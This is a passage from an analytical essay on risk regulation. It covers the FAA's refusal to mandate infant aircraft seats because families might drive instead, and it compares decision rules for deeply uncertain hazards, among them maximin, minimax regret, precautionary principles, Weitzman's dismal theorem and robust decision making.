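Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* quotes a formal steer to the industry in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. Those demands can conflict when an inspector finds a fault in a reactor that ministers badly want to open. Elected ministers can reasonably decide in advance how much risk the public should bear, and Fingleton is right that they have left too much of this to regulators. Letting ministers influence the decision on whether a particular plant meets the standard would be much more dangerous.

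39 Essex Chambers points out that a new test under the 1974 Act could affect every high-hazard industry, not just nuclear power. The government has described its definition as helping nuclear employers, but unless the legislation is limited to them, a change meant to speed up the building of nuclear power stations could also reduce what a chemical company must spend to protect its neighbours.

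## Child seats on aircraft and the risk of driving instead

British operators can refuse a safety measure if it costs far too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air safety, had a different reason for declining to require child seats for babies. It expected the requirement to cause more deaths than it prevented, because parents would have to buy an extra ticket, some would drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. This countervailing risk is mostly an offset, because the car crashes would mainly kill members of the same families.

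### The lap rule

Everyone on an American airliner must wear a seat belt during taxiing, take-off and landing, but an adult may hold a child under two. According to *Collective Wisdom* (Rosenkrans, 2011), this exception was then 58 years old. Lap infants make up about 1% of passengers and travel free on domestic flights.

In 1995, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended ending the exception. The year before, a baby had died in a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, when the mother lost her grip, according to the aviation magazine AIN (2007). The NTSB wanted every infant in a restraint suited to its size, which usually means a car seat strapped into a separate aircraft seat.

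The FAA told Congress the same year that a mandate would prevent at most five deaths in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths, because about 20% of the families would drive instead. The NTSB thought the 20% estimate was too high. A White House commission also called for mandatory restraints in 1996, and by 2003 the FAA was planning to require them after all.

### Working out the break-even share

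Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, didn't try to predict how many families would switch. They calculated how many could switch before the mandate killed more people than it saved. Their inputs were:

- **A = 27.7**: deaths per 100 million boardings on American airlines from 1982 to 2001.
- **s = 0.3**: the share of those deaths in crashes that somebody survived. They assumed that restraints make no difference in other crashes.
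- **r = 0.5**: a restrained infant's risk of dying in a survivable crash, relative to the average passenger's.
- **k = 2.5**: the risk to an infant on a lap, relative to a restrained one.
- **M = 300**: the extra miles a family drives for each flight it gives up.
- **R = 1.5**: road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles.
- **v = 1.5**: an adjustment for the number of people in a family car.
- **c = 0.294**: an adjustment for safer driving. It multiplies 0.7 for drivers aged about 30, 0.6 for not drinking and 0.7 for using mainly rural interstate highways.
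- **n = 3**: the number of family members travelling.

The calculation has three steps, with deaths expressed per 100 million boardings:

lives saved by restraints = A × s × r × (k − 1) = 6.2

net deaths from driving = (M × R × v × c) − (n × A) = 198 − 83 = 115

break-even share = 6.2 ÷ 115 = 5.4%

The subtraction in the second line accounts for the risk of dying in a plane crash, which a family avoids by driving. Without the subtraction, the break-even share would be about 3%.

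Infants board about 6.5 million flights a year, so a child-seat mandate would save about 0.4 lives annually. If 10% of families drove instead, road deaths would rise by 1.3 a year and those families' air deaths would fall by 0.5. After counting the 0.4 lives saved by the seats, the mandate would cause a net increase of about 0.3 deaths a year.

Changing one or two inputs at a time gives these results:

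| Change | Lives saved by restraints per year | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 5.4% |
| 200 miles of driving per flight (M = 200) | 0.4 | 13% |
| Parents drive no more safely than average (c = 1) | 0.4 | 1% |
| Restraints work as well as the data allow (r = 1, k = 4) | 1.6 | 22% |
| One air death per 100 million boardings (A = 1) | 0.015 | 0.12% |

Newman and colleagues thought the break-even share was unlikely to exceed 15%. The last row matters most today, because flying has become much safer since their data were collected. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) put the death rate over the previous four years at 0.3 per 100 million. Even at one per 100 million, which leaves some room for a bad year, restraints would save one baby about every 70 years. The mandate would do more harm than good if just one family in 900 drove instead.

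#### The cost of each life saved

Newman and colleagues also calculated the cost if nobody switched to driving. They assumed 2.5 boardings per round trip, so 6.5 million boardings make up 2.6 million round trips. Each extra dollar per trip would therefore cost families $2.6 million a year, or about $6.4 million per life saved. If an infant's ticket cost $200, the mandate would cost $1.3 billion per life saved.

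At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a seat would be worth buying only if it cost less than about $1.60 per round trip. At the lower air death rate in the table, that limit falls to about six cents.

### The FAA's decision

On 26 August 2005 the FAA withdrew its 1998 notice on child restraints. It said it would pursue other ways to reduce the risk to children, according to the abstract in Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration August 26, 2005* (2005). The agency counted three deaths in 25 years that restraints could have prevented, and said more people might have died if the parents had driven (Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005)).

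The same day, the FAA (2005) made it easier for airlines to use child restraints designed for aircraft, because many car seats perform poorly on planes. In its 1994 crash tests, rear-facing seats for small babies worked well, but all eight forward-facing models let the dummy's head hit the seat in front. The FAA still considered approved car seats much safer than a parent's lap.

A lawyer's commentary, Shackelford's *FAA Decides Not to Mandate Use of Child Safety Seats on Aircraft*, called the FAA's reasoning feeble because the agency had cited no evidence that a mandate would make families drive. The criticism was fair, and the FAA only partly answered it in its 2011 update.

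The agency calculated that a family flying with a baby buys 2.2 tickets on average, so a third full-price passenger would raise its costs by 45%. It then assumed how many families would drive:

| Length of trip | Share of domestic air travel | Families assumed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 miles | 22% | 33% |
| 500–749 miles | 15% | 22% |
| 750–999 miles | 18% | 15% |
| 1,000–1,499 miles | 20% | 5% |

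Overall, 14% of families would switch to driving, adding 6.4 billion miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, that comes to 72 deaths, compared with perhaps one baby saved every 10 to 15 years.

The total contains an error. The FAA multiplied the death rate on interstate highways by 0.53, which it described as Newman and colleagues' adjustment for family drivers. In their paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for driving on rural interstates, so the FAA adjusted for safer roads twice and left out the adjustment for safer drivers. Replacing 0.53 with the paper's factors for age and sobriety lowers the toll to about 57 but doesn't change the conclusion.

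### How many families would really switch?

The switching rates in the table are guesses. The FAA supported them with a review of studies in which a 1% rise in fares reduced demand on short routes by 1.74%. At that rate, a 45% rise would cut demand by roughly half, so a third of families could switch to driving. But some people who give up flying would stay at home, and they don't add to road deaths. The FAA admitted that nobody had established how readily travellers switch from planes to cars.

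It also argued that one-third might be too low, because 95% of travellers on trips under 500 miles already drive. That fact could equally support a lower figure, since parents who fly 400 miles with a baby when nearly everyone else drives probably have a strong reason to fly. A study by or for the Association of Flight Attendants, the largest American cabin crew union, also challenged the FAA's claim, citing low-cost airlines, according to Aviation Week's *AFA Study Faults FAA Policy On Child Safety Seats, Cites Low-Cost Airlines*. Cheap tickets make an extra seat easier to afford, but people who choose airlines by price may also be the most willing to drive instead.

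Newman and colleagues doubted that a survey would help, since parents might not do what they said they would. A better test would compare how often families fly and drive just before and just after a child's second birthday, when they must start buying the child a ticket. It would have to allow for parents who hurry to take a last trip while the child flies free.

#### Road deaths after September 2001

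Americans flew less after hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, and researchers have tried to count the resulting road deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes with those in earlier years and estimated in 2004 that about 350 additional people had died on the roads in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and estimated about 1,500 additional deaths.

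In a 2009 paper, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for weather, long-term trends and other influences. That was nearly three times Gigerenzer's rate for the same period. They estimated as many as 2,300 extra deaths in total.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Airlines had about 54 million boardings a month. If a fifth of those passengers had instead travelled 800 miles by car, with 1.6 people in each car, about 80 more people would have died each month at the national death rate. Gigerenzer's estimate is about 120 a month, so even his may include deaths from other causes. In another 2009 study, Jenny Su and colleagues found that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the north-east, where impaired driving also increased, and suggested that stress was responsible.

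These studies make it plausible that people drive when flying becomes less attractive, but fear of hijackers isn't a good guide to how parents would respond to a higher fare. A more relevant, earlier paper by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon found that passenger numbers fell by about 6% when airports introduced baggage screening, which mainly made flying less convenient. Some of those lost passengers presumably stayed at home instead of driving.

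None of this evidence gives a reliable switching rate. That was a serious gap in 2003, because the rate could have been above or below 5%. It matters much less now because flying is so safe. If only 1.4% of families switched, a tenth of the FAA's estimate, the corrected figures would still imply about six road deaths per decade, compared with at most one baby saved.

### The calls for change in 2025 and 2026

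In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines jet while three babies were travelling on laps. CNN (2025) reported that one mother thought her son had gone through the hole, but none of the babies was hurt. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) criticised the FAA for relying on voluntary use of restraints, which left children under two with "a lower level of safety" than belted adults.

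The formal recommendations the board repeated were milder than the renewed call for a mandate that CNN described. They came from letters the NTSB (2021) had sent after studying turbulence. The board asked the FAA to find out why parents do or don't use restraints, and asked airline associations to encourage their use. The flight attendants' union does want a mandate, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Flight Attendants Want To Make Families Pay A Lot More To Fly* (2025).

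Turbulence is a reasonable worry because it is far more common than a crash. An NTSB investigator described one infant who landed in an empty row behind its mother. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that, as of 2021, the board knew of no serious or fatal turbulence injuries to lap children.

Anthony Brickhouse, a crash investigator, told CNN that the FAA also considers the financial impact of its rules, and advised people to "follow the money". By the FAA's figures, though, airlines would gain from a child-seat mandate. If 14% of families stopped flying and the rest bought an average of 3.2 tickets instead of 2.2, ticket sales to these families would rise by about a quarter.

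The FAA told CNN that it would consider the board's recommendations, and a spokesperson repeated the concern about driving. The lap rule was still in force in September 2026, when Kaufman praised it as thoughtful rulemaking in *Allow Carriers on Planes* (2026). In December the transportation secretary said the government would stop airlines from charging extra to seat young children near their parents (Vasile, *DOT to Ban Extra Fees For Family Seating on Flights*, 2026). That change doesn't require babies to have their own seats.

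### Protecting babies without raising fares

The simplest alternative is to let parents strap a car seat into an empty seat beside them at no charge. The FAA modelled this policy in 1995 and found it far better than a mandate. It costs the airline almost nothing and gives no family a reason to drive. Flights were 83% full on average in 2011, so the policy would help some families, but few at busy times. Safe Ride News' *Safer Airplane Travel With Babies and Young Children* (2026) advises parents to ask for an empty seat and to ask about discounts.

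Empty seats wouldn't be enough to make a mandate workable because, as McKenzie and Lee pointed out in a Cato Institute paper, few parents would risk arriving at the airport to find that their baby had no seat and couldn't board.

Discounted infant tickets can also put more infants in child seats without pushing families to drive, provided the tickets remain optional. Many airlines sold them at half price in 2005, but by 2025 American, Delta, United and Alaska all charged full fare. If child seats were mandatory, even a half-price ticket would raise the average family's costs by about 23%, so some families would drive instead.

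Supporters of a mandate have suggested spreading the cost across all passengers. This would add only about 1% to each fare but affect about 30 times as many people. If everyone responded to price in the same way, roughly as many travellers would switch to the road as before. Spreading the cost helps only to the extent that other passengers, such as business travellers, care less about fares than young parents do.

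Airlines could also lend out restraints that fit their seats. Mansfield and Pellettiere (2025), in *Analysis of Child Restraint System (CRS) Compatibility with Aircraft Seats*, warn that parents who struggle to install a car seat may hold the child instead.

Many other countries use a small belt that loops through the parent's own. The FAA doesn't allow it during take-off and landing, because the adult's body could crush the child in a crash. Kaufman wants the FAA to permit soft baby carriers at those times, and notes that the agency's 1994 tests didn't include them. According to the FAA's *Flying with Children*, federal rules already allow carriers while the plane is cruising, if the airline agrees, so parents may not need a rule change to use them for turbulence.

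## Decision rules for hazards whose probabilities are unknown

The FAA never learned how many families would drive if babies needed their own seats, but flying became so safe that almost any plausible number led to the same decision. Often, though, a regulator's decision does depend on the unknown number. The NRC staff's high estimate of how often a spent fuel pool might catch fire was about forty times their low one, and scientists still disagree about how much harm a few millisieverts of radiation do. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same facts.

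### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes much the same distinction and adds ignorance, where people don't know all the possible outcomes. Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's uncertainty and covers any situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results.

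The chance of dying on a 300-mile drive is a risk, because it can be estimated from the many recorded road deaths. The chance that an earthquake will set fire to a fuel pool is closer to Knightian uncertainty, because this has never happened. The effect of 5 mSv on cancer is deeply uncertain, because scientists disagree about the shape of the dose-response curve as well as its numerical values. An engineer who never thought of a flood that could disable both cooling pumps was ignorant of the hazard.

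Many statisticians reject these distinctions because they think a person can always state a probability, if only as a guess, and should act on it. This is workable for someone deciding alone but harder for a regulator, who has to justify the guess to people whose own guesses would lead to a different decision.

### Four rules applied to one example

Suppose fallout lands on a district of 10,000 people, who will each receive 20 mSv over the next year if they carry on as usual. At ICRP's estimated 5% risk of death per sievert, that means 10 expected deaths. Evacuation would avert the whole dose, but the move would kill 12 people. Sheltering would avert 60% of the dose, but interrupted care would kill two people. Nobody knows whether doses this small are harmless, do harm in proportion to the dose at ICRP's rate, or do three times that much harm.

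All the figures in this table are invented. They show expected deaths from radiation and from the protective measure combined.

| Action | No harm at low dose | Proportional harm | Worse than proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Shelter | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 30 |

**Expected value** requires a probability for each column. If officials choose 80%, 15% and 5%, doing nothing results in 3.0 expected deaths, sheltering in 3.2 and evacuating in 12, so they should do nothing. At 30%, 50% and 20%, sheltering is by far the best option, with 6.4 expected deaths compared with 11 for doing nothing. Evacuation is best only if the chance of worse-than-proportional harm is above 75%.

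Officials with no idea of the probabilities could treat the three columns as equally likely. Expected deaths are then 7.3 for sheltering, 12 for evacuating and 13.3 for doing nothing. But the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they split the first column, "no harm", into two theories, with thresholds at 50 mSv and 100 mSv, it gets half the weight instead of a third. Expected deaths from doing nothing then fall to 10, which makes it look better than evacuating even though there is no new evidence about radiation.

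**Maximin** does not require probabilities. Officials compare the worst result of each action and choose the least bad. Here they would choose evacuation, which has a worst case of 12 deaths, compared with 14 for sheltering and 30 for the third option. But evacuation results in six more deaths than sheltering if harm is proportional to dose, and ten more if low doses are harmless.

Under **minimax regret**, officials compare each result with the best result in the same column and choose the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If they order an evacuation and the dose turns out to be harmless, they have caused 12 unnecessary deaths. The largest regret is 12 deaths for evacuating, 18 for doing nothing and two for sheltering, so they should tell people to shelter.

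Maximin doesn't always favour the more active measure. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and officials could treat it with a chemical that harms land animals. The treatment might save the lake, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. If the lake's death is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so officials following maximin leave the lake alone. But doing nothing could turn out seven points worse than treating the lake, while treating it could turn out at most five points worse than doing nothing, so officials following minimax regret add the chemical. Hansson defends the maximin choice as the precautionary one, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

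A **robustness test** favors an action that does reasonably well whichever assumptions prove right. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. With the 80%, 15% and 5% probabilities, sheltering instead of doing nothing adds 0.2 expected deaths and cuts the worst case from 30 deaths to 14. Evacuating instead of sheltering would cut the worst case by only two more deaths and add 8.8 expected deaths.

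Officials can also compare the actions under many sets of probabilities. Varying the three probabilities in steps of ten percentage points gives 66 combinations. Sheltering comes within two expected deaths of the best action in all 66, while evacuating does so in 14 and doing nothing in 12.

Sheltering does so well partly because of which columns are in the table. If the table had a fourth column, in which low doses do ten times the proportional harm, sheltering would kill 42 people and evacuation still only 12, so minimax regret would favour evacuation. Studies of low doses give some support to a doubling of ICRP's estimate but none to a tenfold increase. Officials could reasonably leave the fourth column out for that reason, but they would then be judging how likely it is. Rules that do without probabilities therefore still require someone to decide which possibilities are realistic.

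### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before the evidence of harm is conclusive. It developed from German environmental policy in the 1970s. By 2003, versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003).

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists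 have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents.

Sunstein borrows a finer classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

- **Nonpreclusion:** uncertainty doesn't prevent a government from regulating.
- **Margin of safety:** limits should be below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- **Best available technology:** operators must install it unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
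- **Prohibition:** governments should ban an activity unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

The filtered vents that NRC staff recommended for American reactors come close to the third version, and Germany's nuclear exit to the fourth.

Sunstein accepts the weak version and thinks it useful against people who demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify direct controls.

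#### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle, which prohibits any action that might cause serious harm, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In the hypothetical district, each of the three actions could kill a dozen people or more, so the rule would forbid all of them. Germany had the same problem when it chose between reactors and coal.

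In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people who apply it consider only some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone benefits, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the strong version is mainly about who has to produce the evidence. On his reading, it requires companies to research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't require the elimination of all risk, and it allows for trade-offs. This is a good defence when a company wants permission to sell a new pesticide and can pay for the tests. It helps much less after an accident has contaminated a district, because there is no applicant to produce the evidence, and officials couldn't prove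 that either staying or leaving is safe.

#### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue a narrower principle in 2006. Drawing on John Rawls, he proposed using maximin only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

1. Decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
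3. The alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The district's case doesn't meet the second condition. Evacuation guarantees that no more than 12 people die, but residents would care a great deal about the difference between 12 deaths and two. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't require officials to evacuate the district.

Spent fuel pools come much closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions. Thinning them out would barely affect electricity bills, a fire could force millions of people from their homes, and the near miss at Fukushima showed that the danger is realistic. The first condition is debatable because NRC staff did calculate frequencies, though over a very wide range. Someone who thinks that range is too unreliable to use has a good case for thinning the pools under Gardiner's rule.

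Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions describe easy decisions. If a precaution is cheap and the alternative may be a catastrophe, most rules give the same answer, so such cases don't show what to do when the precaution is expensive. The pools partly support his objection, because expected value also favours thinning at the highest damage estimate. But at a lower estimate, the expected-value answer depended on the discount rate, while the argument from Gardiner's conditions does not. Gardiner's principle can therefore settle some decisions that other rules leave open.

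#### Steel's requirement of consistency

Steel calls Sunstein's objection one half of a dilemma in which weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. A common reply is to ignore threats that lack minimal scientific support. Steel thinks this fails because the side effects of a precaution can have as much support as the original threat. For example, the deaths of evacuated nursing-home residents are better documented than any cancers from a radiation dose of 20 mSv.

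*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* proposes proportionality, which the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not rule out the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that decision-makers should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. Each version combines a level of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended response, and people can adjust these until the version is consistent.

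Suppose officials in the district reject any action that could plausibly kill more than a set number of people:

| Limit on plausible deaths | Actions that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | None | Inconsistent |
| 12 or 13 | Evacuate | Evacuate |
| 14 to 29 | Evacuate, shelter | Shelter, if it costs less |
| 30 or more | All three | No precaution required |

Steel's approach answers the charge of paralysis, since two of the four ranges lead to a definite precaution. But officials can't choose between those two on consistency alone, and an official who wants to evacuate can get that result by choosing a limit of 13. Officials would have to defend the limit on other grounds, ideally before they know which action it favours.

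The philosopher who reviewed the book for Notre Dame also objects that Steel may count the same worry two or three times, because he wants precaution to influence how scientists assess evidence, how governments choose decision rules and how regulators apply them. The reviewer adds that the principle depends heavily on words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" but gives them no clear meaning.

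#### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Officials can also give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known.

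One way to do this is to start from the worst result and discount the chance of doing better, for example by squaring it. With the probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, doing nothing has a 95% chance of causing no more than 10 deaths and an 80% chance of causing none:

weighted deaths = 30 − (0.95² × 20) − (0.80² × 10) = 5.6

The same calculation gives 4.2 for sheltering and 12 for evacuating. Expected value slightly favoured doing nothing, but a moderately cautious official would choose to shelter, and no official who weighed the outcomes this way would evacuate. The rule still requires probabilities, so officials can use it to be cautious about known risks but not when the probabilities are unknown.

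### Irreversible ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues restrict precaution to a much smaller set of hazards but make it absolute for those. The set contains only hazards that could cause ruin, meaning a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. They argue that cost-benefit analysis is suitable for local harm but not for ruin.

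Part of their argument is about repetition. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving n rounds is:

(1 − p)^n

A gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks safe if taken once. After 10,000 such gambles, the chance of ruin is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. A society that accepts every such gamble because each risk is small will therefore eventually lose everything.

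They also argue that ruin is effectively an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any nonzero probability of ruin therefore carries an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Uncertainty then strengthens the case for caution, because someone who distrusts the models has less reason to rule out ruin.

The repetition argument is sound only if the danger per round doesn't shrink quickly. If engineers halved the risk each year, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin over all future years would be about 1 in 5,000. The argument from infinity is weaker, because it brings back Sunstein's problem. If banning a technology also leaves some tiny chance of extinction, perhaps because the technology would have helped in an emergency, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't decide between them. Taleb and colleagues reply that people can treat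 the ordinary variations of nature as practically riskless, since life has survived trillions of them. That reply covers everyday actions, but it doesn't help people choose between two new technologies.

#### Which hazards qualify

Taleb and colleagues set demanding conditions for invoking the precautionary principle. The damage must be irreversible and able to spread through the whole system, and the largest single event must be able to do far more damage than all the others combined. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because its risks are local and well studied, and would invoke the principle for nuclear energy only at a scale where the harm might no longer be local.

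None of the accidents at issue in Japan, Germany or the United States meets these conditions. Fallout decays, and it thins out as it spreads. Even a pool fire that cost $2 trillion and displaced 15 million people would leave a country able to recover, though its residents would have suffered terribly. An engineered pandemic is a more plausible candidate, because a pathogen copies itself and could reach everyone.

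Taleb and colleagues' main example, genetically modified crops, is less convincing. They argue that modified genes can spread uncontrollably and that people now grow a few crops over enormous areas. Both points show that a mistake could have widespread effects, but not that it could destroy the food supply or the biosphere. They dismiss the possible benefits for hungry people by comparing growing these crops to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, but this comparison assumes that the crops could cause such a catastrophe.

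Taleb and colleagues warn that when people mistake local harm for ruin, overreaction usually does more harm than good, like dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. They prefer removing the source of a threat to adding new interventions. Their warning about smaller hazards fits the evidence from Fukushima well.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion from within standard economics. He asked how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption in a distant future that climate change might have ruined. In Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the answer is:

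E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

- **C** is future consumption after climate damage, with today's level set at 1.
- **η** (eta) measures how much more an extra unit matters to poorer people. At 2, a plausible value, it matters 4 times as much to people with half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it.
- **β** (beta) is the discount for time.
- **E** means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability.

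The theorem follows from what happens when consumption collapses:

1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal bell curve with a known average and spread. Extreme falls become rare faster than an extra unit becomes precious, so E[M] is finite.
2. In reality nobody knows the spread, and researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar but has fatter tails. The probability of an extreme fall now declines only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale.
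3. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially on the same scale. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so E[M] becomes infinite, however many observations there are.
4. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor D on consumption, below which civilisation is lost. The floor depends on λ (lambda), the value that people place on avoiding that loss:

D = (1 + (η − 1) × λ)^(−1 ÷ (η − 1))

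Under the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. With η at 2, the floor is about 0.01 when λ is 100 and 0.001 when λ is 1,000. Before discounting, a one-in-a-million chance of falling to the floor adds 0.01 to E[M] when λ is 100 and 1 when λ is 1,000. In a future without growth or disaster, E[M] would be 1 in total. A tenfold increase in λ, which nobody can measure, therefore makes the catastrophe count a hundred times as much, and it can dominate the calculation.

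#### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, the economist whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too limited for it to apply to a wide range of uncertainties. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus shows with a simpler model that fat tails alone don't make Weitzman's E[M] infinite. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero. Expected utility is then finite if η is below k + 2, and E[M] is finite if η is below k + 1. With k at 1.5, E[M] is finite for an η of 2 but infinite for an η of 3. For E[M] to be infinite, the tails have to be very fat or people very averse to risk. But Nordhaus's model puts the fat tail on consumption itself, while Weitzman's puts it on the logarithm of consumption,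 which makes E[M] infinite far more easily. Nordhaus's result therefore limits how widely Weitzman's theorem applies but doesn't refute it.

His asteroid example is a stronger objection. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that has a minuscule chance of hitting the Earth. Under Weitzman's utility function with no floor, people should pay no matter how small the chance is, even if it is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody would accept that, which suggests that the function is wrong near zero consumption.

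Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy. An infinite expected loss can guide a decision only if some action would change it. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, they have no bearing on how much to spend on deflecting smaller ones.

Weitzman had already responded to the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form. He had also argued in the original article that an arbitrary limit removes the infinity but makes the answer depend heavily on the limit.

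Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer is a sign of a faulty model, but as Weitzman rightly argues, making the answer finite doesn't make it reliable. Nordhaus offers a practical test that both could accept. An earthquake planner first considers only events that occur at least once a century, then repeats the analysis for events that occur once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the recommended building rule soon stops changing, the planner can ignore the remaining tail. If it keeps changing, the policy depends on the tail, and the assumptions about the tail need close scrutiny. The American analysis of spent fuel pools needed the same scrutiny, because a rare, strong earthquake accounted for most of the estimated risk.

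### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for cases where such tests don't settle the matter. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, recommend tools of this kind for climate policy because studies rarely produce agreement on the probabilities. Instead of agreeing on a forecast first and then looking for the best policy, analysts start with possible policies and look for the circumstances in which each would fail:

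1. **Frame the decision.** The parties list their goals, the available actions, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them. They don't have to agree on probabilities.
2. **Run many futures.** A computer calculates how each action performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. **Find the failures.** Analysts identify the conditions under which an action does badly, such as a high dose combined with a slow evacuation.
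4. **Improve the plan.** They add safeguards against those failures, often by planning to change course if a measurement passes a set level.
5. **Compare the trade-offs.** The parties see what each plan gives up in ordinary futures to do better in bad ones. They can then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify the cost.

The last step can help people agree on a decision even if they would never agree on a probability. Residents of the hypothetical district might put the chance of worse-than-proportional harm anywhere from 1% to 60%, but none of them would have grounds to evacuate everyone, because that requires a chance above 75%.

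Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared this approach with alternatives in a computer model of a lake. In the model, pollution brings economic benefits, but above some unknown concentration the lake suddenly fills with algae and may never recover. They tested a strategy that maximised expected utility, a precautionary strategy and three kinds of robust strategy. One robust strategy gave up some performance under the best-guess assumptions to be less sensitive to errors in them, another sought acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and the third kept options open.

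The three robust approaches led to similar choices. Lempert and Collins concluded that these approaches kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults. Robust strategies could be better than the optimal one if the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough alternatives.

The district example shows the need for alternatives. If sheltering were impossible, evacuating could lead to 12 more deaths than doing nothing, and doing nothing could lead to 18 more than evacuating, so neither would be robust. An analyst could help most by devising a third option, as the ICRP does in practice by advising separate preparations for frail patients.

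The lake is a simple simulation, so the results don't show that real officials make better decisions with the method. Analysts still have to choose which futures to include and how much loss is acceptable. If the residents insisted on coming within one expected death of the best action, sheltering would fail in a few of the 66 combinations. Counting the combinations in which an action succeeds gives each one equal weight, which is close to assigning equal probabilities. The method's advantage is that everyone can see and change these choices.

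### When a risk is small enough to ignore

Regulators can't run thousands of simulations for every hazard, so they ignore some risks altogether. They call such risks *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. Fiksel, in *De Minimis Risk*, traces the practice partly to American statutes whose absolute language nobody could realistically satisfy. One, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that cause cancer, but the Food and Drug Administration interpreted it to cover only those with a risk above one in a million.

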